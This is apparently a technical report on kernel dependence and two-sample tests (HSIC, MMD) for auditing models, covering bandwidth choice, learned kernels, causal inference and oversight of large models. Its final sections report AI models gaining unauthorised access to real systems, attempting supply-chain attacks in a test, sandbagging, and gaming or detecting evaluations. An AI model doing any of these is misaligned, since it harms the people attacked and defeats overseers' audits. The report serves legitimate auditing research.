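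With equality kernels, nine applicants (three of each age) are enough for a significant result. There are 84 ways to choose the three acceptances, and only three of these choices consist of one whole age group, so the p-value is 3/84, or 0.036. With linear kernels, a permutation test on a large sample gives a significant result only about 0.6% of the time. This is less often than for independent variables, because the sample covariance varies less in these data than in shuffled data.

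### Bandwidths that are too small or too large

A Gaussian kernel can behave like either of these kernels, depending on its bandwidth σ. As σ shrinks towards zero, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) tends to 0 for any two different values and stays at 1 for identical ones. For age groups, which many applicants share, the result is the equality kernel. In data where no two items are identical, such as a layer's activations, the Gram matrix K becomes the identity matrix, and the numerator of the HSIC estimate becomes

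tr(KHLH) → tr(HLH)

When the kernel bandwidth is close enough to zero, the dependence estimate no longer depends on which x is paired with which y. Every shuffle gives the same value as the real data, so the p-value is 1 and the test has no power. MMD fails in the same way, because its estimate no longer depends on which items belong to which sample. At bandwidths slightly above this limit, the few closest pairs of items determine the result.

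As σ grows, the kernel approaches

1 − ‖x‖²/2σ² − ‖x′‖²/2σ² + ⟨x, x′⟩/σ²

Centring removes the first three terms, because each is constant along a row or a column of the Gram matrix. The last term is the linear kernel divided by σ², and the division does not change the p-value. With very wide kernels on both variables, an HSIC test can therefore detect only linear dependence, and an MMD test only a difference in means.

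Between these extremes, a wide kernel can still detect nonlinear dependence, but it needs more data. In the lending example, with a wide Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ on age and the equality kernel on the decision, HSIC is about 2/(27σ⁴). Chance fluctuations come mostly from the linear part of the kernel and are of order 1/(nσ²), so the required sample grows in proportion to σ². At a bandwidth of 10, reaching 80% power takes about 1,500 applicants.

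If two distributions differ in their means, however, a wide kernel is a good choice. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) shows that, for a fast version of MMD, power against such differences no longer depends on the bandwidth once it is at least of order √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Smaller bandwidths typically give less power.

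A poor bandwidth makes a test miss real effects, but it does not cause extra false alarms if the auditor chose it before seeing the data. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 in three simulated settings. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% at every bandwidth, but power was noticeably lower at both ends of the range.

### Why a characteristic kernel is not enough

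A test with a characteristic kernel will eventually detect any fixed difference, because its threshold shrinks as the sample grows. But it may need far more samples than anyone could collect. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* gives an extreme example, in which two normal variables are drawn independently and the fifteenth decimal place of the second is then replaced with that of the first. A test with a Gaussian kernel would need an enormous number of samples to detect the dependence, but one with a kernel that compares only the fifteenth digits would need just a handful of pairs.

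A kernel with fewer features can also do better in less contrived cases. Every feature adds random error to the estimate, whether or not the distributions differ in it. Suppose a kernel has 20 independent, equally weighted features, and two groups differ in the average of only one. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 2.7 times as many people as with a kernel that contains only that feature. *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) points out that kernels that ignore unimportant features can therefore have more power than characteristic ones. This is also why the Hamming kernel outperformed the equality kernel in the API audits. But no amount of data will reveal a difference in a feature that the kernel leaves out.

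### The median heuristic

The default bandwidth for a Gaussian kernel is the median distance between pairs of items. If each of d coordinates has a variance of 1, this distance is about √(2d). *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* calls the median bandwidth a reasonable default because it is at the edge of the range that the paper's theory of mean differences covers. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) tried bandwidths on either side of the median for a related test, in 100 and 200 dimensions, and found that the test lost power only when the bandwidth was too small. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) also describes the rule as safe in many circumstances, but notes that there was little theory to explain why.

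A permutation test remains valid even though the median comes from the data. As Biggs and colleagues explain, an auditor may use all the data to choose a kernel if the choice ignores which sample each item came from. Shuffling the sample labels then leaves the kernel unchanged. The same holds for HSIC if the auditor computes a separate median for each variable, because shuffling the pairs changes neither median.

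The heuristic fails when the distributions differ at a scale far from the median distance. In the standard Blobs benchmark, both distributions consist of nine clusters with the same centres. The clusters are round in one distribution, while in the other each has its own shape. The median distance mostly reflects the gaps between clusters, but the distributions differ only in the shapes of the clusters. An audit of a language model could run into a similar problem if the model's activations form clusters by topic and fine-tuning changes only the variation within each topic.

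Irrelevant coordinates can also hide a dependence. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* adds coordinates of pure noise to two dependent variables. HSIC with median bandwidths detects the dependence in a reasonably large sample when there are four dimensions in total, but has difficulty detecting it when there are 10 or 15.

### Learning a kernel on part of the data

An auditor can instead learn a kernel from the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) notes that methods for doing this differ mainly in how they separate learning from calibration, the step that sets the threshold. One option is to split the data. The auditor uses the first part to find the kernel that maximises

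J = MMD²/σ₁

which is the ratio that dominates the power formula in large samples. The auditor then runs a permutation test on the second part with that kernel. Maximising MMD² itself would be a mistake, because multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without changing the p-value.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, apply this method to kernels that contain a neural network φ:

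k(x, y) = [(1 − ε)·κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε]·q(x, y)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's features and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. The factor q prevents very different inputs from counting as similar, and a positive ε guarantees that the kernel is characteristic. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, which has the same shape everywhere, a deep kernel can adapt to each cluster in a problem like Blobs.

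They compared deep kernels with Gaussian kernels whose bandwidth they had chosen by the same criterion, and with a test based on how accurately a trained classifier tells the two samples apart. The table shows how often each method detected the difference at the 5% level:

| Comparison | Items tested per sample | Gaussian kernel | Classifier accuracy | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 3,000 | 38% | 26% | 40% |
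| Real and generated handwritten digits | 400 | 36% | 65% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 1,031 | 32% | 45% | 74% |

The deep kernel helped much more with images than with the collision data, which had only four variables. These figures also exclude the training data. In the last row, for example, each method trained on another 1,000 images from each dataset.

Researchers collected CIFAR-10.1 as a second test set to match CIFAR-10, but image classifiers do worse on it. The researchers looked for a difference between the two sets of images with what was in effect a classifier test and found none. A test using the deep kernel usually detects a difference.

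Classifier tests are MMD tests with a learned kernel. Suppose the kernel is 1/4 when a classifier assigns both items to the first sample, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues show that MMD then equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 1/2. The kernel's only feature is the classifier's yes-or-no answer, so it ignores the classifier's confidence. The training objective also affects power. Across four benchmarks, deep kernels had an average power of 76% when trained to maximise J, 65% when trained to maximise MMD, and 60% when trained as classifiers.

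### Learned kernels for independence tests

*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* extends the method to HSIC, with one network for each variable, trained to maximise HSIC divided by its standard deviation. One experiment tested for dependence between the direction of a simulated rat's head and the activity of eight of its brain cells. Tests with Gaussian kernels performed poorly even after tuning, while the learned kernels reached full power with fewer test samples.

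An auditor could instead train a two-sample test to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. This worked less well in almost every setting, because an estimate based on a single shuffle is noisier than the usual HSIC estimate.

The paper also proves that HSIC is at most twice the mutual information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), provided the kernel on pairs never exceeds 1. In the lending example, an HSIC of 4/27 implies at least 0.11 bits of mutual information, while the true figure is 0.92. An auditor can therefore use HSIC to put a lower bound on how much information a model leaks, and a better kernel can raise that bound.

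Splitting the data leaves less of it for testing. In the earlier example with acceptance rates of 70% and 50% and 100 people per group, using half of them to choose a kernel that is no better than the default lowers power from 83% to about 53%. In the experiments on independence, methods that used all the data for testing did better than some of the learned kernels on small datasets but worse than them on large ones. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that a very small training set can also produce a kernel that fits noise. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on power which suggests that the training set should grow roughly as N^(3/4), where N is the total sample size, so a large audit can use a smaller share of its data for training.

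### Combining many bandwidths

The best bandwidth depends on something the auditor does not know. Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, prove that a bandwidth proportional to N^(−2/(4s + d)) achieves the minimax rate, where s describes how smooth the difference between the densities is. Their test, MMDAgg, does not need to know s because it tries many bandwidths on the full dataset:

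1. By default, it uses ten bandwidths, from half the smallest distance between items in different samples to twice the largest, each larger than the last by the same factor.
2. It computes MMD² at every bandwidth for the real data and for 2,000 shuffles, which gives one p-value per bandwidth.
3. It uses another 2,000 shuffles to find the highest cutoff for these p-values at which no more than 5% of shuffles would pass at any bandwidth.
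4. It reports a difference if the real data pass this cutoff at one or more bandwidths.

A Bonferroni correction for ten bandwidths would set the cutoff at 0.5%, but neighbouring bandwidths usually give similar results, so the cutoff from step 3 can be much higher. The overall false-alarm rate still stays at or below 5% at any sample size, and the test comes very close to the minimax rate. Schrab and colleagues found no loss of power even with 12,000 kernels. On images, MMDAgg had almost as much power as tests that use neural networks. HSICAgg applies the same procedure to HSIC, with a bandwidth for each variable.

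Biggs and colleagues avoid the second set of shuffles by merging the results into one statistic. In its basic form, MMD-FUSE is

(1/λ) · log[ (1/r) Σ_k exp(λ · MMD²_k) ]

where the sum runs over r kernels. This is a soft maximum, which is never more than log(r)/λ below the largest MMD² value. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) objects to using the plain maximum because it rises as an auditor adds kernels, whether or not they are relevant. A permutation test allows for this, since the maximum also rises for shuffled data. The more serious problem, which the paper also mentions, is that MMD² has a different typical size at each bandwidth, so the bandwidths with the largest values can dominate. Biggs and colleagues therefore also offer a version that normalises the values first.

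Adding kernels to a combined statistic can reduce power. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) combined 20 kernels on Blobs in *DUAL* and found that some random subsets of five did better than all 20 together. This is consistent with the result for MMDAgg, which runs a separate test for each kernel, so a weak kernel adds no noise to a strong one. They also found that the most powerful kernel was not always the best one to add to another. A weaker kernel that captured different information helped more, unless it was too weak to detect much by itself.

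The method learns a set of kernels on half the data and gives less weight to kernels that repeat each other. On the other half, it adjusts the kernels' results for their correlations and keeps only the components with the same sign as in training. When there is nothing to detect, each component has about a 50% chance of being kept, and the permutation-like procedure that sets the threshold accounts for this. The method had more power than MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and a single deep kernel on three two-sample benchmarks, and more than HSICAgg on three independence benchmarks.

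Chatterjee and Ramdas combine Gaussian kernels at one, two and four times the median bandwidth in their martingale test and report that using several kernels can significantly increase its power.

### Choosing a kernel to get a result

An auditor who wants to find a violation can try several kernels and report the one with the smallest p-value. As with testing many layers, this can push the false-alarm rate far above 5%, even though tests with similar bandwidths give correlated results. Automatic selection causes the same problem if it uses the test data. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* warns that a test rejects far too often when its kernel is chosen for the highest estimated power on the same data. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) shows how to correct the threshold for this selection, but Biggs and colleagues report that the resulting test has low power in practice.

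A company that wants to pass has an easier task because it needs only one kernel that misses the problem. The lender above could choose a linear kernel and pass more than 99% of the time, however many applicants the auditor examined. A Gaussian kernel with a very small bandwidth would look more respectable because it is characteristic, but it would detect almost nothing in data without repeated values. The choice of kernel can also change a descriptive finding, as the bandwidth did in the study of reasoning models by Yauw and colleagues.

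The best protection against either side choosing a convenient kernel is to fix the kernel before anyone sees the data. The plan should also fix the preprocessing, because rescaling a coordinate or using a different text encoder changes the distances between items, which has the same effect as changing the kernel. Instead of giving a number for the bandwidth, the plan can specify a rule, such as using the median distance in the pooled data or running MMDAgg with its default bandwidths. MMDAgg is particularly suitable because it combines tests over several bandwidths, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the right one and neither side can pick one that favors it.

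An auditor can learn the kernel from data and still fix it before the test. They can split the data and try any number of kernels on the first part, as long as they run only one test on the second. The plan must also fix the split, since an auditor who dislikes the result could otherwise draw another split and start again.

If a developer learns the kernel before the audit, they can train the model to pass that test. The auditor can keep the audit plan secret and publish only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that can later be used to prove the plan has not changed.

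Choosing a kernel in advance protects against false alarms better than against missed violations, because the chosen kernel can still be a poor one. Before accepting a pass, a regulator could require the auditor to plant known violations and check that the test detects them with the chosen kernel and sample size. For the lender, the auditor could simulate decisions that favour one age group at a time. A linear kernel would probably detect a preference for the young or the old but would miss a preference for the middle-aged.

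## Whether dependence shows that a model uses information

With a well-chosen kernel and a large enough sample, an auditor can establish that a model's output depends on an attribute Z. Reporting that the model uses Z, meaning that changing Z with all else fixed would change the output, takes a further inference:

1. Z and the output are statistically dependent.
2. Everything else that affects the output is, taken together, independent of Z.
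3. Therefore, changing Z alone would change the output, at least in some cases.

The argument is valid, but a permutation test supports only the first premise. If the auditor tested a representation rather than the output, the argument also needs the premise that later layers respond to the part of the representation that carries Z. Inferring from independence that the model does not use Z fails whenever the effects of Z cancel across the population.

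### Dependence without use

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple case in which the second premise is false. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. With equality kernels, HSIC between the second input and the output is 1/4, the same as for the first input, though the model never uses the second input.

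The same confusion affects Shapley values. One way to remove a feature is to average the output over the values that feature takes given the remaining features. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average, and this method assigns 1/4 to each input. Drawing the removed feature from its overall distribution instead assigns the full 1/2 to the first input and nothing to the second. Janzing and colleagues argue for using the overall distribution because it matches what happens when someone sets an input by hand, which breaks its link with the other inputs. Their argument needs no theory of how the features relate in the outside world, because a program's inputs cause its output however those features are related.

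### Use without dependence

Suppose a lender numbers its applications, and its model accepts even-numbered ones from group A and odd-numbered ones from group B. Let Z be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let W be 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one. The output is Z XOR W, which is 1 when the two differ. If W is a fair coin independent of Z, the model accepts half of each group. Group and decision are then independent, so HSIC is zero under every kernel. Yet changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision.

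The dependence is exactly zero only if W is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If W equaled 1 in 55% of cases, the model would accept 55% of group A and 45% of group B, and an auditor with about 390 applicants per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) uses a noisy version of this example to show how the faithfulness assumption can fail. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection. In some standard families of models, exact violations have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random, although the paper cites work that found apparent violations surprisingly often in finite samples. The probability-zero result gives little reassurance about a model trained with a fairness penalty, because that training pushes the parameters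 toward values at which the dependence vanishes.

### Early evidence from probes

Whether later layers respond to the information in a representation is an empirical question, and language-model researchers have studied it for years. In 2020, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the language model BERT by removing information from its last layer. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the commonest answer. They then measured how well BERT predicted words, which it did with 94% accuracy before any removal:

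| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Named entities | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 12% | 56% |

Probes recovered phrase boundaries well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately after this information was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used it. Removing the same number of random directions is an essential control. To remove grammatical dependency labels, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12%.

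Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from the models' representations with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for models trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In models that started with random word vectors, accuracy was only 60–63%.

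### Interventions on activations since 2025

More recent studies change activations directly and find mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects the model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count objects, then copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, probes read the count from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, but copying one object's activation from a two-object image could change the answer for a one-object image from 1 to 2.

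Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an accurate probe can point in a direction that is useless for changing the model's answers. They fitted linear probes that predict people's birth years from activations in Llama-2-7B. Then they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same component from another person's. If the model uses that direction, its answer should move to the second person's decade. With ordinary least squares, the mean squared error of the answers was 13.7, the same as with no swap. Ridge regression, with the penalty that worked best for swaps, reduced it to 7.1, and a method that learns the direction from the effects of swaps reduced it to 6.4.

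The cause lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with birth year, σ² is its variance, n is the number of prompts and λ is the penalty. When λ is zero, a small chance covariance gets a very large weight wherever the activations hardly vary. Held-out data exposed the bad probe on Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. On a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences, however, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one and still had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues also show why a failed intervention is weak evidence that a model does not use some information: Llama did use birth year, only not along the direction that the first probe found.

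The mismatch remains even with a better probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for changing the model's behaviour. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the two classes' means.

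A probe can also combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. Deleting the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of true-or-false answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The difference between the first two rates may be smaller, because when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, these rates were 12.2% and 8.5%.

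The medical study *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence about a case and how much steering changed the answer (r = −0.002). *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found, conversely, that the direction with the strongest causal effect in Qwen3-VL-8B was poor for decoding. It distinguished two tasks with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. A probe on the whole layer had 100% accuracy, so the information was present, but not along that direction.

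Decodable information does sometimes influence a model's behaviour. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied how models that take audio input handle prosody, the rhythm and intonation of speech. Shifting a late layer's activations towards the average for one category of prosody moved the models' answers towards that category. Without the shift, the answers reflected only part of the information about prosody that a probe could recover.

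### Conditioning and joint testing

One fix is to condition on the other inputs. If a model decides by postcode alone, group and decision are independent among people with the same postcode. In the XOR example, group fully determines the decision among even-numbered applications, so conditioning on W shows that the model uses group, which HSIC missed. But the test has to examine each value of W separately, because the effects for even and odd numbers are opposite and cancel in a test that averages over W, such as CONDOR.

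Conditioning assumes that the auditor has every other input that matters and that Z still varies once those inputs are fixed. The second assumption fails in the example from Janzing and colleagues, where the two inputs are always equal, so no amount of data can separate them. Conditional tests are also statistically harder when the inputs are continuous. An auditor who knew the exact average features of both tested variables, given the other inputs, could run a valid test that detects any fixed dependence in a large enough sample, as He and colleagues prove.

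Another option is to test several variables jointly. Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*, point out that an auditor can treat Z and W as a single variable, whose Gram matrix is the entry-by-entry product of the two separate ones. When Z and W are both fair coins, HSIC between this pair and the XOR output is 1/8 with equality kernels. But, as with pairs of image patches, it would also be positive if the output depended on W alone. Their Lancaster interaction test avoids this by measuring the size of

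P(Z,W,Y) − P(Z,W)P(Y) − P(Z,Y)P(W) − P(W,Y)P(Z) + 2P(Z)P(W)P(Y)

where Y is the output. This expression is zero whenever one of the three variables is independent of the other two together.

Joint tests can reveal hidden use, but they can also flag a variable that is only a proxy for one the model uses. Suppose Z is an exact copy of W, the model returns W, and W is 1 a tenth of the time. The Lancaster interaction is then about 0.04 with equality kernels, although the model does not use Z. Joint tests can also miss use if the auditor leaves out a relevant variable. If the output is the XOR of ten fair coins, it is independent of any nine of them.

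### Randomising the input or activation

An auditor who can run the model can make the second premise true by setting Z at random, like the random masks in the image audit. A dependence beyond chance then shows that the model uses Z.

Randomisation alone doesn't fix the XOR problem. If the auditor assigns groups at random and leaves the application numbers unchanged, the model still accepts half of each group. The auditor has to submit each file with both values of Z and compare the outputs file by file, not just their distributions. In the XOR example, every decision changes. If W is the model's own sampling noise, the auditor must also use the same random seed for both runs.

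To interpret an intervention, we have to assume that it changes only Z, which is easier to arrange for a field in a form than for a direction in a layer. Changing activations can also push them to values that never occur naturally and trigger pathways that the network does not normally use. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying values from real prompts, and amnesic probing uses random deletions to measure how much damage any change of the same size would do.

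Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) found in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* that dependence measured after randomising a variable can help diagnose a model's errors. They trained networks to predict two binary variables, A and B, from points in a plane, using a separate set of features for each. B equalled A in 39,600 training points and was set at random in another 400. One network predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but only 58.56% when B was random, so it had been relying on B. Its two sets of features were still dependent on the random-B data, with a normalised HSIC of 0.786, although A and B are independent there.

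Across networks of many sizes, the rank correlation between this dependence and the relative loss of accuracy was 0.81. Large losses always came with strong dependence, but some networks with strong dependence lost little accuracy, possibly because the dependence can also arise when the features for B contain information about A, which does not harm predictions of A. Sreekumar and Boddeti then penalised the dependence during training, on the random-B points only, and rewarded features for depending on their own labels. With 5% of the training data randomised, accuracy on A under random B rose from 71% to 86%.

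### Which audits observed and which intervened

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. By this standard, most of the kernel audits are observational:

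| Audit | What the auditor changed | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, CONDOR | Nothing | Rank depends on the attribute among people with the same task features |
| Two networks, CKA | Nothing | The layers represent the tested inputs with similar or different geometry |
| Erased representation, HSIC or probes | Nothing | The attribute is still present |
| Unlearning, HSIC | Nothing | Activations on deleted examples resemble those on seen or unseen examples |
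| Hallucination, HIDE | Nothing | The score predicts which answers match the reference |
| Reasoning peaks, HSIC | Nothing; a separate experiment banned words | Banning certain words lowers accuracy |
| Incoming data, MMD | Nothing | Recent inputs differ from earlier ones |
| API, MMD | The prompts | Two systems respond differently to the same prompts |
| Image patches, HSIC | Which patches are visible | Showing a patch changes the output on masked versions of the image |

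The stronger, causal reading that Ferrara gives CONDOR's results also needs the assumption that the ranker had no other relevant information.

API audits fall between observation and intervention. The auditor sends both systems the same prompts, so a difference in replies cannot come from a different mix of questions. But the auditor does not make the internal changes that could reveal the cause.

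An auditor with access to the model can also answer some counterfactual questions. Rerunning the model on one applicant's file with a different entry for gender shows whether that entry changed the decision. It does not show what would have happened if the applicant had been another gender, because their first name, work history and much else in the file might have been different too.

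## Whether these tests suit the oversight of large models

Rerunning a lending model on one applicant's file works because an auditor can read the result at a glance. But large language models write whole programs and work as agents for hours, and often nobody has the time or expertise to check what they produce. Supervising systems whose work people cannot check item by item is called scalable oversight. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a common approach in which one frontier model (one of the most capable available) reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. Kernel tests are more limited. They can show whether a system behaves differently under two conditions, without judging any single piece of work.

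### What kernel tests offer

Suppose a company worries that its AI code reviewer is lenient towards programs written by AI. An auditor could take 400 programs, label each one "written by a person" or "written by AI" at random, and compute MMD between the two sets of reviews. A difference larger than chance would explain shows that the label affects the reviews, even if nobody at the company knows what a correct review would be. But a reviewer that misses the same flaws under both labels would pass, because the test only checks whether the reviews differ between labels.

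The permutation test keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level no matter how complicated the reviews are, which isn't guaranteed when a language model is asked whether two sets of reviews differ.

Some kernel tests also need only a model's outputs. Gao and colleagues used text alone to estimate the MMD between every pair of 13 language models, including five closed models from OpenAI. Models from the same family were generally closer to each other than models of the same size.

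The amount of computation needed for the statistic depends far more on the number of samples than on the size of the model. The Gram matrix for 1,000 replies has a million entries whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 8 trillion. But if each sample is an agent's attempt at a task that takes hours, producing a few hundred samples may cost more than the rest of the audit.

Another advantage of testing activations with MMD and HSIC is that neither needs readable reasoning or interpretable internal representations to work. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists both among the properties that current oversight depends on and that future models may lose. It also lists models' limited ability to game evaluations, and a model that games the audit can defeat MMD and HSIC too.

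### Finding a reference

HSIC requires a value for a named variable on every item, and no dataset has reliable labels for "deceptive intent". MMD requires a trusted reference sample. Auditors can generate one from an open model's published weights, but they have no equivalent source for a new frontier model.

The previous version of a model is a poor substitute because successive versions nearly always differ. Using ten completions per prompt and comparing them character by character, the Hamming test distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B 76% of the time. An auditor learns little from a significant result when the developer has deliberately changed the model.

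The auditor can often use the model as its own reference by changing one condition at random, as in the code-review example. The auditor can also allow a tolerance, as Richter and colleagues did, but someone then has to decide how much change is acceptable.

### Seeing where two samples differ

A p-value does not explain what changed. The witness function goes some way towards an explanation. Its estimated value at any text is the text's average similarity to the first sample minus its average similarity to the second. Suppose an auditor sorts replies by their first word and uses the equality kernel on the three categories:

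| First word | Old version | New version | Witness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 60% | 20% | +0.4 |
| "Sorry" | 10% | 50% | −0.4 |
| Anything else | 30% | 30% | 0 |

MMD², the sum of the squared witness values, is 0.32, and their signs suggest that the new version refuses more often. With the Hamming kernel, the auditor can similarly list the tokens and positions that contribute most to the difference.

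A Gaussian kernel on sentence vectors gives no such list. The auditor can still rank thousands of replies by their witness values and read the few dozen at each end, but has to guess what the replies at each end have in common. Some replies will also rank high by chance, partly because each reply's witness value includes its perfect similarity to itself. It is safer to estimate the witness function on half the replies, rank the other half, and test any guess on new replies.

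An auditor who needs a clearer answer can build the kernel from interpretable features. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that records whether an automatic checker accepts an answer. With that feature, the test rejects only if the two models differ in accuracy. For an agent, the features might record whether it asked for permission or deleted a file. The test will then miss any change that the chosen features don't record.

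### Rare and serious behaviour

Kernel tests compare averages, and the worst behaviour may be far too rare to affect an average measurably. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found four incidents, or about one in 120 million transcripts if each incident involved one transcript. The sample an MMD test needs grows with the inverse square of this share. If the test could detect a difference from 100 transcripts that all contained misbehaviour, it would need more than 10¹⁸ transcripts to detect it at this rate.

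Anthropic found the incidents through a targeted search. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This kind of search can also miss incidents. An earlier one, covering about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set with internet access that contained the fourth incident.

A kernel test becomes useful once someone can recreate the situation in which a behaviour occurs, but it is little help in finding dangerous situations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of a UK AISI test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted to attack real people through software they rely on (a supply-chain attack). The model often attacked in the copies too. If a change of instructions cut the attack rate from 20% to 10%, about 200 runs under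 each set of instructions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Blind spots in the encoder

A test that compares texts by their vectors from a neural encoder cannot detect a change that the encoder does not capture. An encoder that mainly captures topic might place "I deleted the backups" very close to "I did not delete the backups". A small encoder may also fail to capture what matters in work that only a frontier model could have produced. The test would then run into the original problem of scalable oversight, which is how to check work that is beyond the checker's ability.

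The Hamming kernel needs no encoder, and it kept its statistical power better than the other kernels as Gao and colleagues lengthened completions from 1 to 50 tokens. But an agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, and two runs that do the same work will seldom have the same token at the same position.

Auditors can use several encoders and combine the results as they would for several kernels. They can also plant changes, such as reversing the meaning of one sentence in a tenth of the transcripts, and check that the test detects them. The audited model's own activations may capture more than any outside encoder does, but training can shape those activations to pass the test.

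### Probes, autoencoders and written descriptions

Auditors can also use trained probes or sparse autoencoders to look for differences, or prompt a language model to describe how samples of text differ.

| Method | Access | Labels | Main cost | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on outputs | Text | The source of each text | Generating samples | Whether the samples differ, with examples |
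| HSIC on activations | Activations | The variable's value for each item | Comparing all pairs | Whether activations depend on the variable |
| Trained probe | Activations | The variable's value for each item | Labelling examples | A prediction for each item |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | None for training | Training on a very large set of activations | Features that differ, which someone must interpret |
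| Written description | Text | The source of each text | Having a model read the samples | A readable hypothesis |

A language model can write a convincing description of how two samples differ even when they differ only by chance, so the auditor needs to check the description on fresh replies. A human or automatic judge can mark whether it fits each reply, without knowing which version of the model wrote it, and the auditor can then compare the two versions' rates with a permutation test. If the description fits 30% of the old version's replies and 45% of the new version's, a kernel with this one feature gives an MMD² of 0.15², or 0.0225. The auditor can test autoencoder features and probe scores in the same way, provided the replies in the test weren't used to choose them.

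Few studies compare kernel tests directly with other auditing methods. Deep kernels outperformed classifier tests on photographs, and nonlinear probes recovered gender information that FairSplit's HSIC training had failed to remove, but neither comparison involved a language model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared kernel tests, sparse autoencoders and written descriptions on the same altered language model.

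An auditing game would be a good way to find out whether kernel dependence tests suit the oversight of large models. In such a game, one team alters a model and another tries to find out how. UK AISI published one in December 2025 that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in evaluations.

No one appears to have published a kernel test on the activations, written reasoning or long agent transcripts of a current frontier model. Models with 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 3, are among the largest that kernel studies of activations have covered. Developers already use some alternatives to kernel tests on their best models, and UK AISI's May report lists probes among the methods in use.

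### When the model suspects a test

A kernel test's guarantees cover only the population the auditor sampled. If a model behaves differently when its inputs look like part of an audit, the auditor may learn little about its behaviour in ordinary use, however many samples they collect.

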